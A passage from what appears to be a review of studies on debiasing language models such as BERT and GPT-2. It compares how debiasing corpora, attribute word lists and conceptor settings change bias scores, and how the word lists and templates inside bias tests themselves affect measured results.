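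Trhlik and colleagues also ran a rewriting model over the BabyLM corpus in chunks of 128 tokens. For each chunk, their program picked a demographic word at random and had the model change the person's gender or race, trying further words until something changed. Gender changed in 79.0% of the chunks and race in only 5.9%, presumably because the text contained far more gendered words.

### GPT-2 with one list and three corpora

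Xie and Lukasiewicz tested the effect of the corpus by applying CDA to GPT-2 with the same gender list each time and changing only the text. Their main experiments used English Wikipedia with one sentence per training example, averaging about 107 tokens. For the comparison, they joined the Wikipedia sentences and cut them into blocks of 1,024 tokens. They also cut blocks of that length from 1% of OpenWebText, a public imitation of the private web corpus OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The results with adapter tuning were as follows.

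| Debiasing corpus | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-2) | 56.87 | 62.65 | 29.7 |
| Wikipedia, single sentences | 51.15 | 60.50 | 34.9 |
| Wikipedia, 1,024-token blocks | 59.92 | 62.31 | 34.5 |
| OpenWebText, 1,024-token blocks | 56.87 | 61.94 | 33.1 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the same method appears to reduce gender bias, increase it or have no effect, depending on the debiasing corpus. The original GPT-2 assigns the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability in 149 of the test's 262 gender pairs, and the debiased versions do so in 134, 157 and 149. The three corpora rank in the same order on StereoSet, but there every debiased version scores at least slightly better than the original. Perplexity hardly differs between the three versions, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the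 differences in bias scores.

Each figure comes from a single run. For Wikipedia sentences, Xie and Lukasiewicz also report five runs, which average 52.29 on CrowS-Pairs with a standard deviation of 1.13, so the single run in the table scored slightly better than average. If runs on blocks vary about as much, the gap of nearly nine points between sentences and blocks is far too large to be explained by the random seed. The three-point gap between Wikipedia blocks and OpenWebText blocks is less certain, and on StereoSet those two corpora differ by only 0.37.

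The other training methods give some support to both differences. Prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors inside each layer, scored 55.34 on CrowS-Pairs with Wikipedia sentences, 58.40 with Wikipedia blocks and 53.44 with OpenWebText blocks. Prompt tuning scored 52.29, 56.87 and 53.05 with the same three corpora. Full fine-tuning, which updates all of GPT-2's parameters, varied little, with scores of 56.87, 56.49 and 55.73. OpenWebText blocks gave better scores than Wikipedia blocks of the same length under all four methods, which is modest evidence that the source matters.

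#### Why shorter examples might help

Xie and Lukasiewicz suspect that long examples dilute the training signal from swapped words. GPT-2's training loss is an average over all the tokens in an example, so a swapped word accounts for about 1/107 of the loss in a typical sentence and 1/1,024 in a block. But a block holds about ten times as much text and normally about ten times as many gendered words. If gendered words are equally dense in the sentence and block versions, their total share of the loss is the same in both, and averaging alone can't explain the result.

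The density may well differ, though. The CDA procedure drops any example that contains no listed word. When each example is one sentence, every sentence that remains has a listed word in it. When the examples are blocks, a single "he" is enough to keep a whole block, including all the sentences that mention nobody. (This assumes that the program cut the text into blocks before it swapped the words, and the paper doesn't make the order clear.)

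Long examples also give the model an easier way to predict a gendered word. Halfway through an altered biography, GPT-2 can predict "she" from the ten earlier instances of "she", without relying on any link between "she" and "engineer". A single sentence has fewer such clues, so training on it is more likely to change the link itself. Xie and Lukasiewicz tested neither possibility.

#### Why familiar text might help

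The paper attributes OpenWebText's advantage to the limited capacity of adapter tuning, which trains about 304,000 parameters, compared with 124 million in GPT-2. If some of those parameters go towards adjusting to an encyclopaedia's style, fewer remain for reducing bias. OpenWebText resembles GPT-2's pre-training corpus, so it requires less adjustment.

Full fine-tuning fits the explanation that familiar text helps most when a method trains few parameters. It trains all of the model's parameters, and switching from Wikipedia blocks to OpenWebText blocks mainly improved its perplexity, from 56.5 to 38.3, while its StereoSet score got slightly worse. Prompt tuning fits less well. It trains only 12,288 parameters and so should benefit most from familiar text, but its scores improved less than those of prefix tuning, which trains 24 times as many. The amount of text may also differ between the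 two sources, since the main Wikipedia experiments used 20% of the augmented corpus.

Training on single Wikipedia sentences gave the best stereotype scores under adapter tuning but harmed fluency the most under full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on these sentences raised perplexity from 29.7 to 80.5, even though the test text also comes from Wikipedia. This is likely because the perplexity test uses inputs of up to 992 tokens, and training on isolated sentences weakens the model's use of long contexts.

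Parihar and colleagues also argue for staying close to the pre-training corpus, but their reason is fluency. They argue that swapping words changes how often short word sequences occur, and that a model trained on the swapped text drifts away from the language it first learned. Their rewriting with Llama 3 did protect the language modelling score, but it also changed the length and content of each sentence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of closeness to the pre-training corpus.

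### The number and variety of source sentences

SentenceDebias uses its corpus only to estimate the bias subspace. It does no further training, so diluted loss and a shortage of trainable parameters can't affect it. Liang and colleagues tested separately how the number and the variety of source sentences affect the subspace estimate. Their sources range from Wikipedia, which averages 24 words per sentence, to the dialogue of a television comedy, which averages 8.

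To test the effect of corpus size, they divided 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts and estimated the bias subspace from every combination of parts. They removed each subspace from versions of BERT already fine-tuned on particular tasks, then averaged the absolute effect sizes of six SEAT tests. With more sentences, the average effect size fell in the version trained to judge film reviews. In the version trained on question answering, it fell at first and then quickly levelled off.

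An experiment on source variety kept the total at 1,080 sentences and drew them from one, two, three or all four of Reddit, film reviews, opinion videos and Wikipedia. The average effect size fell as the number of sources grew. Because the figure for one source is an average over all four, this shows that a mixture reduces measured bias more than a typical single source, but not that it does so more than the best one.

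Liang and colleagues also found that the results became more stable with more sentences and, for the question-answering version, with more sources. This is partly due to the design. Any two combinations of four parts out of five share three parts, so they should give similar results, and there is only one way to use all five. A fairer test of stability would draw large samples that don't overlap.

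Debiasing can reduce bias measured on SEAT without a corpus of natural sentences. When Liang and colleagues put the attribute words into SEAT-style templates, BERT's average effect size fell from 0.354 to 0.298, compared with 0.256 when they used natural sentences. The templates gave more than half the reduction that natural sentences did, although their resemblance to SEAT's own sentences may have favoured them.

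### Adding text about other groups

A corpus with plenty of material about the groups of interest can still give a worse result because of what else it contains. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) trained BERT and three related models on sentences from HolisticBias, a collection of templates that other researchers built to test models for bias. A typical sentence is "What do you think of middle aged dads?" During training the model has to fill in the hidden word "dads".

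They compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all sentences, with their own method, RobustDebias. It belongs to a family of methods that minimise the loss of whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x;\theta), y)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $P_g$ for the sentences in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one prediction. RobustDebias uses no attribute list. A second network sorts the sentences into groups by their vectors and gives extra weight to kinds of bias that are rare in the data. The method then trains on the largest losses in each group.

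Gandhi and colleagues prepared three training sets. All three contain the same 157,076 sentences about gender, race and religion, and two of them add sentences about other characteristics. BERT's stereotype scores on StereoSet were:

| Training set | Sentences | Share about gender, race and religion | Ordinary training | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, race and religion only | 157,076 | 100% | 59.15 | 52.25 |
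| Plus social class, nationality and sexual orientation | 234,513 | 67% | 61.49 | 54.32 |
| Plus body type, age and ability | 686,657 | 23% | 63.93 | 56.46 |

On BERT, scores get worse as the added material grows, under both RobustDebias and ordinary training. The corpus changed the final score by about four points, but RobustDebias's score stayed about seven points better than that of ordinary training on the same text.

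The other models behaved differently. On ALBERT, a version of BERT that shares parameters between layers, the score after ordinary training rose from 62.35 with the smallest set to 70.15 with the largest, while the score under RobustDebias stayed within 0.3 points. Stability on StereoSet doesn't guarantee stability on other benchmarks. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT's religion score under RobustDebias was 50.89 with the smallest set and 62.86 with the largest, which equals its score without any debiasing.

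Gandhi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mix of topics in the largest set, where only a minority of sentences concern gender, race or religion. They attribute the better language modelling scores to the larger amount of text. The design can't separate the effects of topic mix and size, because the largest set also has the smallest share of relevant sentences.

One of their follow-up experiments counts against the minority explanation. They first trained each model on the gender, race and religion sentences alone, then trained it further on the additional sentences. BERT under RobustDebias still ended at 56.51 after the further training on body type, age and ability sentences, practically the same as the 56.46 from mixed training. Later training on other topics seems to have undone much of the earlier gain. It is unclear how noisy these figures are, because the main text describes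 a single training run per method and the appendix describes an average of five seeds.

### Extra training without debiasing

Further training on almost any text can change a bias score, even when the training isn't meant to reduce bias. Liang and colleagues measured an effect size of 0.254 in BERT for the association of men's and women's names with mathematics and the arts. After ordinary fine-tuning on film reviews, the effect size was 1.153. After fine-tuning on question answering, it was −0.581, an association in the opposite direction.

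*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model, Llama. The study measured how fine-tuning shifts bias in the model's internal vectors, averaged over 24 social groups. The shift was 0.270 with one dataset and −0.112 with another. The standard deviations across three random seeds were only 0.013 and 0.024, so the choice of data mattered far more than the random seed. Neither dataset was used for debiasing, and the measure is not a standard bias test.

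A debiasing study therefore needs, as a control, a copy of the model trained on the same text without the swaps. Meade and colleagues' survey lacked this control, and *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* criticises several earlier studies for leaving it out.

### Changing the pre-training corpus itself

Trhlik and colleagues ran controls of this kind from the start of pre-training. Because pre-training a model like BERT takes them over 500 hours on a graphics processor, they used a smaller-scale substitute, a BERT-like model trained on the BabyLM corpus in about 30 hours. They measured its bias as the average of its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores.

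Trhlik and colleagues first applied counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) for gender to the whole corpus, which grew by about 59%. As a control, they duplicated as many randomly chosen sentences as CDA had added, without changing them. They compared all the models over the same 140,000 training steps, so that a larger corpus didn't mean more training.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) clearly reduced bias, while training on duplicated text reduced it only slightly. Both caused a similar early loss in grammar and world knowledge, which the CDA model nearly recovered with longer training. Most of the bias reduction therefore came from balancing the gender words, and much of the early loss in performance came from repeating text. Repeating the CDA run with four random seeds gave nearly the same curves.

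Other edits to the corpus reduced bias without swapping any words. Automatic classifiers marked 3.39% of the BabyLM sentences as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences noticeably lowered bias and slightly lowered performance. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences lowered performance about as much but didn't lower bias as much. When Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences politely, bias fell only a little, possibly because the rewriting introduced some of Llama's own biases. The tone of a corpus can thus contribute to bias, as can the balance of its attribute words, and an attribute list doesn't address tone.

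The rewriting model that changed gender in 79.0% of the chunks lowered bias more than CDA did and slightly improved performance. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that its more varied wording and its coverage of race helped. The wording seems the more likely explanation, because few chunks had a change of race.

These results matter for larger models only if a model trained on the BabyLM corpus responds to debiasing as BERT does. Besides differing in group words, the BabyLM corpus has a higher share of toxic sentences than the reconstructed BERT corpus (3.12% versus 0.95%), and its text is at the reading level of a child of ten to twelve. To check whether the two models respond alike, Trhlik and colleagues applied the same existing debiasing methods to both, including SentenceDebias, INLP and CDA, and used Wikipedia as the debiasing corpus for those three.

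The changes in bias and performance matched closely in the two models, with a canonical correlation of 0.981. This statistic is the highest correlation between any weighted combination of the changes in one model and any such combination in the other. It ignores differences in scale, so two models could reach a correlation of 1 even if debiasing had twice the effect on one of them. It also tends to be high when there are few data points, and this comparison had only about eight interventions. A second BabyLM model, with the same architecture and corpus but 1,500 passes over the text instead of 20, reached only 0.796. The response to debiasing therefore depends on how long a model trained on its corpus as well as on what the corpus contains. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using their small model to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

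## An experiment that varies corpus and list together

The comparisons so far changed either the attribute list or the debiasing corpus. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022) changed both in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*. They debiased BERT for gender with three corpora and five versions of the attribute list, and scored all 15 combinations on the same six SEAT tests. The average effect size was 0.620 before debiasing. The best combination lowered it by 42%, to 0.358, and the worst by 1%, to 0.612.

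### Soft projection with a conceptor

SentenceDebias is a hard projection, which means it completely removes a few directions (usually one, according to *FairLangProc*). The method here is a soft projection, which uses a matrix called a conceptor to shrink every direction by its own amount. Outside debiasing, *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) uses conceptors to steer models by changing their internal vectors to influence their output.

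To build a conceptor, a researcher collects the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that the model gives to the attribute words wherever they occur in the corpus. The conceptor is the matrix $C$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - Cx_i\|^2 + \alpha^{-2}\|C\|_F^2 .$$

The first term is small if $C$ reproduces the attribute-word vectors. The second is the sum of the squared entries of $C$, weighted by a setting $\alpha$, and it penalises reproducing directions that the vectors hardly use. The solution is

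$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $C$ keeps what is typical of attribute words, and debiasing needs the opposite, so the method multiplies each sentence vector by $\neg C = I - C$. This is the NOT operation.

Yifei and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1. If the attribute-word vectors have a mean square of $\sigma$ along one of the main directions of $R$, then $\neg C$ keeps the fraction $1/(\sigma+1)$ of any vector's component in that direction. For example, if $\sigma$ is 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, $\neg C$ keeps a tenth of the 3 and four fifths of the 4 in the sentence vector $(3, 4)$ from the earlier example of hard projection. The result is $(0.3, 3.2)$, compared with $(0, 4)$ under hard projection.

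Unlike SentenceDebias, a conceptor starts from the attribute-word vectors themselves, so the list doesn't need pairs and can include thousands of first names. The drawback is that the matrix captures gender along with anything else these words share or differ in.

### What goes wrong when a list mixes kinds of words

*The Role of Protected Class Word Lists in Bias Identification* (Sedoc and Ungar, 2019) plotted this effect for BERT and for ELMo, an older model that also gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Occurrences of "man" and "woman" separated cleanly along the leading direction. Adding "Mary" and "John" made the leading direction separate names from ordinary nouns. Adding "boy" and "girl" instead made it separate adults from children, so removing that direction would mostly have removed information about age.

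The pair male/female performed poorly even when used alone. Writers seldom use these words as nouns for people, and more often apply them to animals (a male parrot) or to exceptions (a male model). ELMo's vectors for "man" and "woman" did not separate on the plane defined by male/female, but they separated well on the plane defined by John/Mary. All of this evidence comes from plots, and Sedoc and Ungar left a systematic study of word lists to future work.

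They recommend splitting a mixed list into lists of similar words, building a conceptor for each, and combining the conceptors with an OR operation. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, defined OR by adding the underlying matrices. If $C$ comes from $R$ and $B$ comes from $Q$, both with $\alpha = 1$, then

$$C \vee B = (R + Q)(R + Q + I)^{-1}, \qquad \neg(C \vee B) = (R + Q + I)^{-1}.$$

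Pooling all the words into one list gives a different result from OR, because $R$ is then an average over all occurrences and the list with more occurrences has more weight. Suppose family words occur 100 times and names 900 times, and each kind has a mean square of 9 along its own direction and zero along the other's. Pooling lowers these mean squares to 0.9 and 8.1, so the method keeps 53% of the family-word direction and 11% of the name direction, whereas OR keeps 10% of each.

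OR also shrinks vectors more strongly overall. If the two kinds of words were equally common, pooling would keep 18% of each direction, and OR would still keep only 10%. An advantage for OR could therefore come from its equal weighting or simply from stronger shrinkage. Yifei and colleagues mention in a footnote that searching over values of $\alpha$ didn't help, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, but the footnote has no figures. (Their algorithm listing leaves out the division by $n$. Without it, OR and pooling would produce the same matrix. The two score differently in the experiment, so the code presumably does divide.)

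### The 15 combinations

The three corpora differ in style and range:

- The Brown Corpus is a collection of formal texts in 15 genres.
- The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains 10,662 film reviews.
- The Reddit corpus, which Liang and colleagues also used, comes from forums about relationships, electronics and politics.

Yifei and colleagues use three basic lists. Their "pronoun list" has 22 words, all taken from the word lists of the older test that SEAT extends. Only six are pronouns, and the others are words like "grandmother" and "male". The extended list has 388 words, including "cowgirls" and "testosterone", and the name list has 7,578 first names. The other two versions combine all three lists, one by pooling them and the other with an OR operation.

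For each listed word, they found the sentences of at least four words that contained it and took the word's vector in each sentence from BERT's last layer. They then built the conceptor from these vectors. The average SEAT effect sizes after debiasing are shown below, with means added.

| Attribute list | Brown | SST | Reddit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.464 | 0.488 | 0.580 | 0.511 |
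| Extended | 0.386 | 0.387 | 0.507 | 0.427 |
| Names | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.612 | 0.507 |
| All three, pooled | 0.396 | 0.473 | 0.514 | 0.461 |
| All three, OR | 0.358 | 0.416 | 0.523 | 0.432 |
| Mean | 0.398 | 0.457 | 0.547 | 0.467 |

The corpus mattered more than the list here. The corpus means span a range of 0.149, compared with 0.084 for the list means. The corpus accounts for about 68% of the variance in the 15 scores, the list for 23%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 9%. These shares would change with other corpora and lists. With three corpora as similar as three encyclopaedias, the list would probably have accounted for more of the variance than the corpus.

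The effect of the combination is clearest for names. The name list lowered the average effect size by 0.233 on Brown, almost the same as the extended list's 0.234, but by only 0.099 on SST and 0.008 on Reddit. A researcher who had tried only Brown would have concluded that a list of names works about as well as a list of gendered nouns, even though names had almost no effect on Reddit.

Much of the difference comes from the SEAT test that links men's and women's first names with mathematics and the arts. The name list lowered that test's effect size from 0.937 to 0.187 on Brown but raised it to 0.964 on Reddit.

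Yifei and colleagues suggest that Reddit did badly because its style is probably the least similar to that of SEAT's sentences. This doesn't explain why using Reddit hurt results more for names than for other words. People in forums about electronics and politics may use few first names. The list also includes "Storm", "Cooper", "Chuck" and "Richmond", so if the search ignored capitalization, it would have counted a comment about a storm as containing a name. The paper doesn't report how often each list matched each corpus, which would be the obvious way to check.

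### How well the recommendations hold up

Yifei and colleagues recommend using a cleaner corpus, mainly Brown, and combining the lists with OR. In the grid, Brown has the lowest score for every list, although with the extended list it is only 0.001 lower than SST. A second table in their appendix gives different scores for two of the SST combinations: 0.346 for the extended list and 0.391 for OR. With those figures, SST with the extended list would have a lower score than every other combination in the grid, including Brown with OR.

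It is also unclear whether cleanness made the difference. Brown is formal and varied, and Liang and colleagues had found that more varied sources lowered SEAT scores. But variety can't explain why SST's film reviews did better than Reddit, which covers three subjects, and formality can't either, since Yifei and colleagues class both corpora as informal. The ranking of the corpora changed on BERT-tiny, a two-layer version of BERT, though Reddit still came last. The starting score was 1.200, and the mean over the five lists was 0.798 with SST, 0.847 with Brown and 1.016 with Reddit.

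OR scored best on Brown, but the extended list did better on the other two corpora and had a slightly lower mean, 0.427 against 0.432. Because each combination of corpus and list has only one score and no error estimate, that gap is too small to favour either. OR has a clearer advantage over pooling the same words, at least on Brown and SST.

OR had the lowest score on all three corpora with BERT-tiny, but it did not do as well with GPT-2. With Brown as the corpus, GPT-2's average effect size fell from 0.285 to 0.114 with the pronoun list, 0.122 with the extended list, 0.190 with pooling, 0.236 with OR and 0.272 with names. The pronoun list, the best of the five on GPT-2, was the worst on BERT with the same corpus.

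The name list probably worsened the OR combination's results on GPT-2. With the name list alone, one SEAT effect size went from −0.510 to 0.713, a larger association in the opposite direction. OR gives names as much weight as the other lists, so its results depend partly on how good the name list is.

### Removing outliers from the lists

Yifei and colleagues also tried dropping words whose vectors lie far from the others. They mapped the high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique that largely keeps neighbours together, and discarded words beyond a cut-off controlled by a setting $p$. All 7,988 entries of the pooled list remain at $p = 0.5$ and above, 6,902 remain at 0.4, and 1,087 remain at 0.1.

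The paper's definition of the cut-off doesn't match these counts. It uses the distance between the $p$-th and $(1-p)$-th percentiles, which is the same for $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, so both settings should keep the same words. Anyone repeating the experiment would need the code.

The following means are over the five lists for BERT. The unfiltered SST figure uses the appendix's second set of scores.

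| Corpus | No filter | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 0.398 | 0.377 | 0.376 | 0.391 | 0.487 |
| SST | 0.444 | 0.424 | 0.433 | 0.448 | 0.506 |
| Reddit | 0.547 | 0.518 | 0.555 | 0.572 | 0.576 |

On every corpus, light filtering helped a little and the strictest filter made the mean worse. The best score, 0.311, came from Brown with OR at $p = 0.4$. By the paper's count, that filter removed 2,135 of the 7,578 names but no words from the pronoun and extended lists, so the improvement from 0.358 to 0.311 seems to come from a better list of names. On Reddit, stricter filtering of the names raised the score to 0.665 and then 0.680, worse than BERT without debiasing.

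Filtering at $p = 0.4$ also strengthens the case for OR, whose mean over the three corpora is 0.368, against 0.409 for the extended list. At 0.3 and 0.2 the extended list is ahead again. Across the 15 combinations of corpus and filter setting, the extended list has the lowest score in seven and OR in four. Yifei and colleagues call OR the most robust choice, which is true in the sense that its worst score in any setting is 0.541, while every other list exceeds 0.600 in at least one.

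### Choosing the settings on the test that measures success

Yifei and colleagues tested BERT with all 75 combinations of three corpora, five word lists and five filter settings. They scored each combination on the six SEAT gender tests and chose the one with the lowest score, 0.311, which they label "tuned". They then compared that score with other methods' scores on the same six tests, without setting aside any SEAT tests for the comparison.

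The lowest of 75 scores will partly reflect luck. It was also picked from many combinations of corpus and list, while the SentenceDebias score of 0.434, from Meade and colleagues' survey, used one of each. Only 26 of the 75 conceptor settings scored below 0.434, and the average of all 75 is 0.470. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher would have to run the same search for SentenceDebias, or choose the conceptor's settings on some SEAT tests and report results on the others. INLP's score in the survey, 0.204, is lower than any of the 75.

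Results on other models give a rough idea of how much the search contributed. The default setting is Brown with OR and no filter.

| Model | Before debiasing | Default setting | Tuned on SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 0.358 | 0.311 |
| GPT-2 | 0.285 | 0.236 | 0.095 |
| BERT-large | 0.332 | 0.207 | not tuned |
| GPT-2 large | 0.812 | 0.639 | not tuned |
| GPT-J | 0.940 | 0.833 | not tuned |

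On GPT-2, the reduction is 17% with the default setting and 67% with the tuned one, which uses the filtered pronoun list. On BERT, the default already achieves most of the reduction, but it is also the best unfiltered combination in the BERT grid. The three untuned models come closest to a fresh trial. Their scores fell by 38%, 21% and 11%, so the method lowers SEAT scores without a search, though by less than the headline results suggest. Yifei and colleagues expect tuning to lower these scores much further, and on SEAT it probably would, for the reason just given.

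Yifei and colleagues did check the tuned BERT on a different test, WinoBias, in which a model has to work out which occupation a pronoun refers to. The gap in performance between male and female pronouns narrowed from 38.3 to 22.3 points, but the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences widened from 11.2 to 27.0. They regard this as an acceptable trade-off between two kinds of bias, but it is hard to call the setting a general success when the model's reliance on occupational stereotypes more than doubled.

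The tuned conceptor doesn't appear to damage BERT's general ability. Its average on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, rose from 77.74 to 79.51. About 70% of that rise comes from a single task, so it is weaker evidence that the conceptor improves general ability.

Yifei and colleagues also placed a conceptor after each of BERT's layers and trained the altered model further on Wikipedia. This lowered the SEAT average to 0.280 and the two WinoBias gaps to 17.0 and 4.1, but the GLUE average also fell, to 76.71. During training, the SEAT score dropped early, then fluctuated and rose again, so the result depends on when training stops as well as on the corpus and the list.

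### The earlier failure on BERT

Three years before, the same approach had given erratic results on BERT. Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, used BERT-large, took the sentences from Brown, and built conceptors from pronoun, extended and name lists. WEAT, the Word Embedding Association Test, is the word-level test that SEAT extends. Its effect sizes for gender were:

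| Attribute list | Career and family | Mathematics and arts | Science and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 1.21 | 0.23 | −0.91 |
| Pronouns | 1.31 | 0.15 | −1.23 |
| Extended | 1.33 | 0.06 | −1.10 |
| Names | 0.92 | 0.75 | −0.93 |
| All three, pooled | 0.63 | 0.43 | −0.38 |
| All three, OR | 0.97 | −0.07 | 0.97 |

The average absolute effect size rose from 0.78 to between 0.83 and 0.90 when each list was used separately. Pooling lowered it to 0.48 and OR lowered it to 0.67, the reverse of their order on Brown in the later grid. (The OR entries for career and science have the same effect size and p-value, so one may be a copying error.) The method worked much better on older static vectors. With GloVe, for example, OR changed the career effect size from 1.78 to −0.51.

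Karve and colleagues suggested that $\alpha$ might need tuning for BERT, or that the lists didn't capture gender adequately. Yifei and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the earlier paper, blame the choice of attribute words. They add in a footnote that they fixed coding issues. They also now average the vectors of the pieces when BERT splits a word, as it may do with a rare name like "Tawsha".

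The later results cast doubt on word choice as the explanation. Both papers use the Brown corpus and draw their word lists from the same sources. The later paper's default setting filters out no words, yet it lowered BERT-large's SEAT average from 0.332 to 0.207. The corrected code, the averaging of word pieces, and the switch from WEAT to SEAT are at least as likely to have made the difference. So is the choice of layers, since Karve and colleagues used BERT's last four and found that effect sizes varied widely between layers.

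## How a bias test's own words, items and size move the score

A model's bias score can change with the word lists and example sentences chosen for the test, so a measured bias reduction depends on the test as well as on the debiasing method. The evidence below comes from static word vectors and from language models released by 2022.

### Where the test words come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 much-cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers took words from a corpus, and seven reused lists from earlier bias research. Six borrowed from psychology and other social sciences, and five picked words by hand. A few used dictionaries, crowdworkers or government statistics. (Some papers used several sources.)

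Many of the lists contain words that distort the result. A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with domestic work partly compares words for women with themselves. A list of unpleasant words includes "cancer", which may occur more often near words for one group for reasons unrelated to prejudice. A list for ugliness, which crowdworkers helped to check, includes "fat" and "wrinkled". Antoniak and Mimno also object to reductive definitions, such as lists that treat gender as two opposites or use names to represent race. Two surname lists meant to distinguish Black from White Americans both contain "Harris" and "Robinson".

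One study of how much the choice of list matters took as its example the question of whether reviewers write about women more negatively in some genres than in others. It trained word vectors separately on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of history and biography, then used six published lists of words for women to measure how close those words were to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying results in the history and biography reviews. Depending on the list, the difference between the two genres ranged from not significant to large.

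The six lists are not really interchangeable. One mixes "she" and "woman" with "Mary", another includes "empress", "witch" and "policewoman", and a third consists of stereotypically female occupations such as "nanny" and "librarians". The occupation list measures something different from the others, so some disagreement is unsurprising. History reviews may also be a harder case, because they are likely to mention empresses and witches when discussing wars and trials.

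A replication by van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), *[Re] Badder Seeds*, found the same kind of variation between the six lists. The original code was not public, so the team rebuilt the experiments from the paper's description and from emails with Antoniak. They could not match the original vocabulary sizes. For the Wikipedia corpus, for example, they counted 228,318 different words, while the original paper reported 546,828.

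### Frequency, pairing and similarity

Antoniak and Mimno list several features of words that can change a score even when every word on the list is a sensible choice. They rely on earlier work for two of these features, frequency and part of speech. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT, the word-level test that SEAT extends, gives distorted results unless paired words are about equally common, and that a researcher could pick words to get a desired result. Brunet and colleagues (2019) found that changes to the training corpus affect the score more when the test words are rare.

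Antoniak and Mimno tested the pairing of words themselves. Like SentenceDebias, some methods find a bias direction from the differences within matched pairs such as man/woman and father/mother. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for gender and one for family:

- man $(1, 0)$ and woman $(-1, 0)$
- father $(1, 3)$ and mother $(-1, 3)$

With the usual pairs, both differences are $(2, 0)$, so the leading direction is purely gender. If the same two lists are reordered so that man is paired with mother and father with woman, the differences become $(2, -3)$ and $(2, 3)$. Their squares sum to 8 along the gender coordinate and 18 along the family coordinate, so the leading direction is now family.

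Vectors trained on *New York Times* articles showed a similar pattern. With the usual gender pairs, one direction dominated, and "she" and "pregnant" were near one end of it while "his" and "baseball" were near the other. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, no single direction dominated. In the replication, "she" and "his" were close together on the shuffled direction.

Shuffling the published pairs for social class, such as richest/poorest, had the opposite effect and increased the share of variance that the leading direction explained. This does not mean that shuffled pairs measure class better, because the shuffled pairs in the example above also produce a dominant direction, and it is the wrong one. Shuffling made no significant difference for lists of Chinese and Hispanic surnames, which have no natural partners.

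Similar lists are also hard to tell apart. Antoniak and Mimno generated many artificial pairs of lists from Wikipedia nouns and found a correlation of −0.67 between the similarity of two lists and the share of variance that the leading direction explained. The replication confirmed this negative relation for the Wikipedia and newspaper corpora, but in the Goodreads reviews it was nearly absent or slightly positive. A second measure, the distance between the two lists when the whole vocabulary is ranked along the bias direction, fell as similarity rose in every corpus. A check on a word list in one corpus may therefore give a different result in another.

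### Templates and sentence vectors

SEAT's templates, such as "This is the ___", are meant to add no meaning. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, checked whether such templates are interchangeable. They drew 20 random sets, each with ten stereotypically male and ten stereotypically female professions, and scored BERT's gender bias on every set with every template. If the templates are neutral, a set that scores high with one template should also score high with another.

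They did this with two kinds of vector. SEAT normally uses the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, which stands for the sentence as a whole. The alternative is the vector of the inserted word. The correlations for some of the template pairs were:

| Templates | Sentence vector | Word vector |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the ___" and "That is the ___" | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| "This is the ___" and "Here is the ___" | 0.67 | 0.90 |
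| "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there" | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person" | −0.33 | 0.83 |

With sentence vectors, even templates using "this" and "that" give only loosely related scores. When Delobelle and colleagues used word vectors, the same 20 sets gave correlations above 0.8 for many template pairs. The low correlations with sentence vectors therefore can't be due only to the sets having similar bias, which would make their scores differ mostly by noise. The choice of vector could help explain why Liang and colleagues and Meade and colleagues started from such different SEAT averages for BERT.

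Delobelle and colleagues also compared whole tests across five models. SEAT and CrowS-Pairs correlated at 0.50. SEAT correlated at −0.38 with the log probability bias score, which measures how likely BERT is to fill a blank with a word for each group. With only five models, neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a correlation of about 0.88 or more in either direction.

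### Four tests of the same associations

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reimplemented four tests that descend from WEAT and applied them to the same associations. Two are versions of SEAT, one with sentence vectors and one with word vectors. CEAT replaces the templates with sentences from Reddit comments and combines the results of many samples. The fourth is the log probability bias score, abbreviated to LPBS. Their results for BERT include:

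| Association tested | SEAT, sentence vector | SEAT, word vector | CEAT | LPBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects with pleasantness | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Men or women with career and family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| White men or Black women with stereotypes of each | −0.53 | 1.49 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

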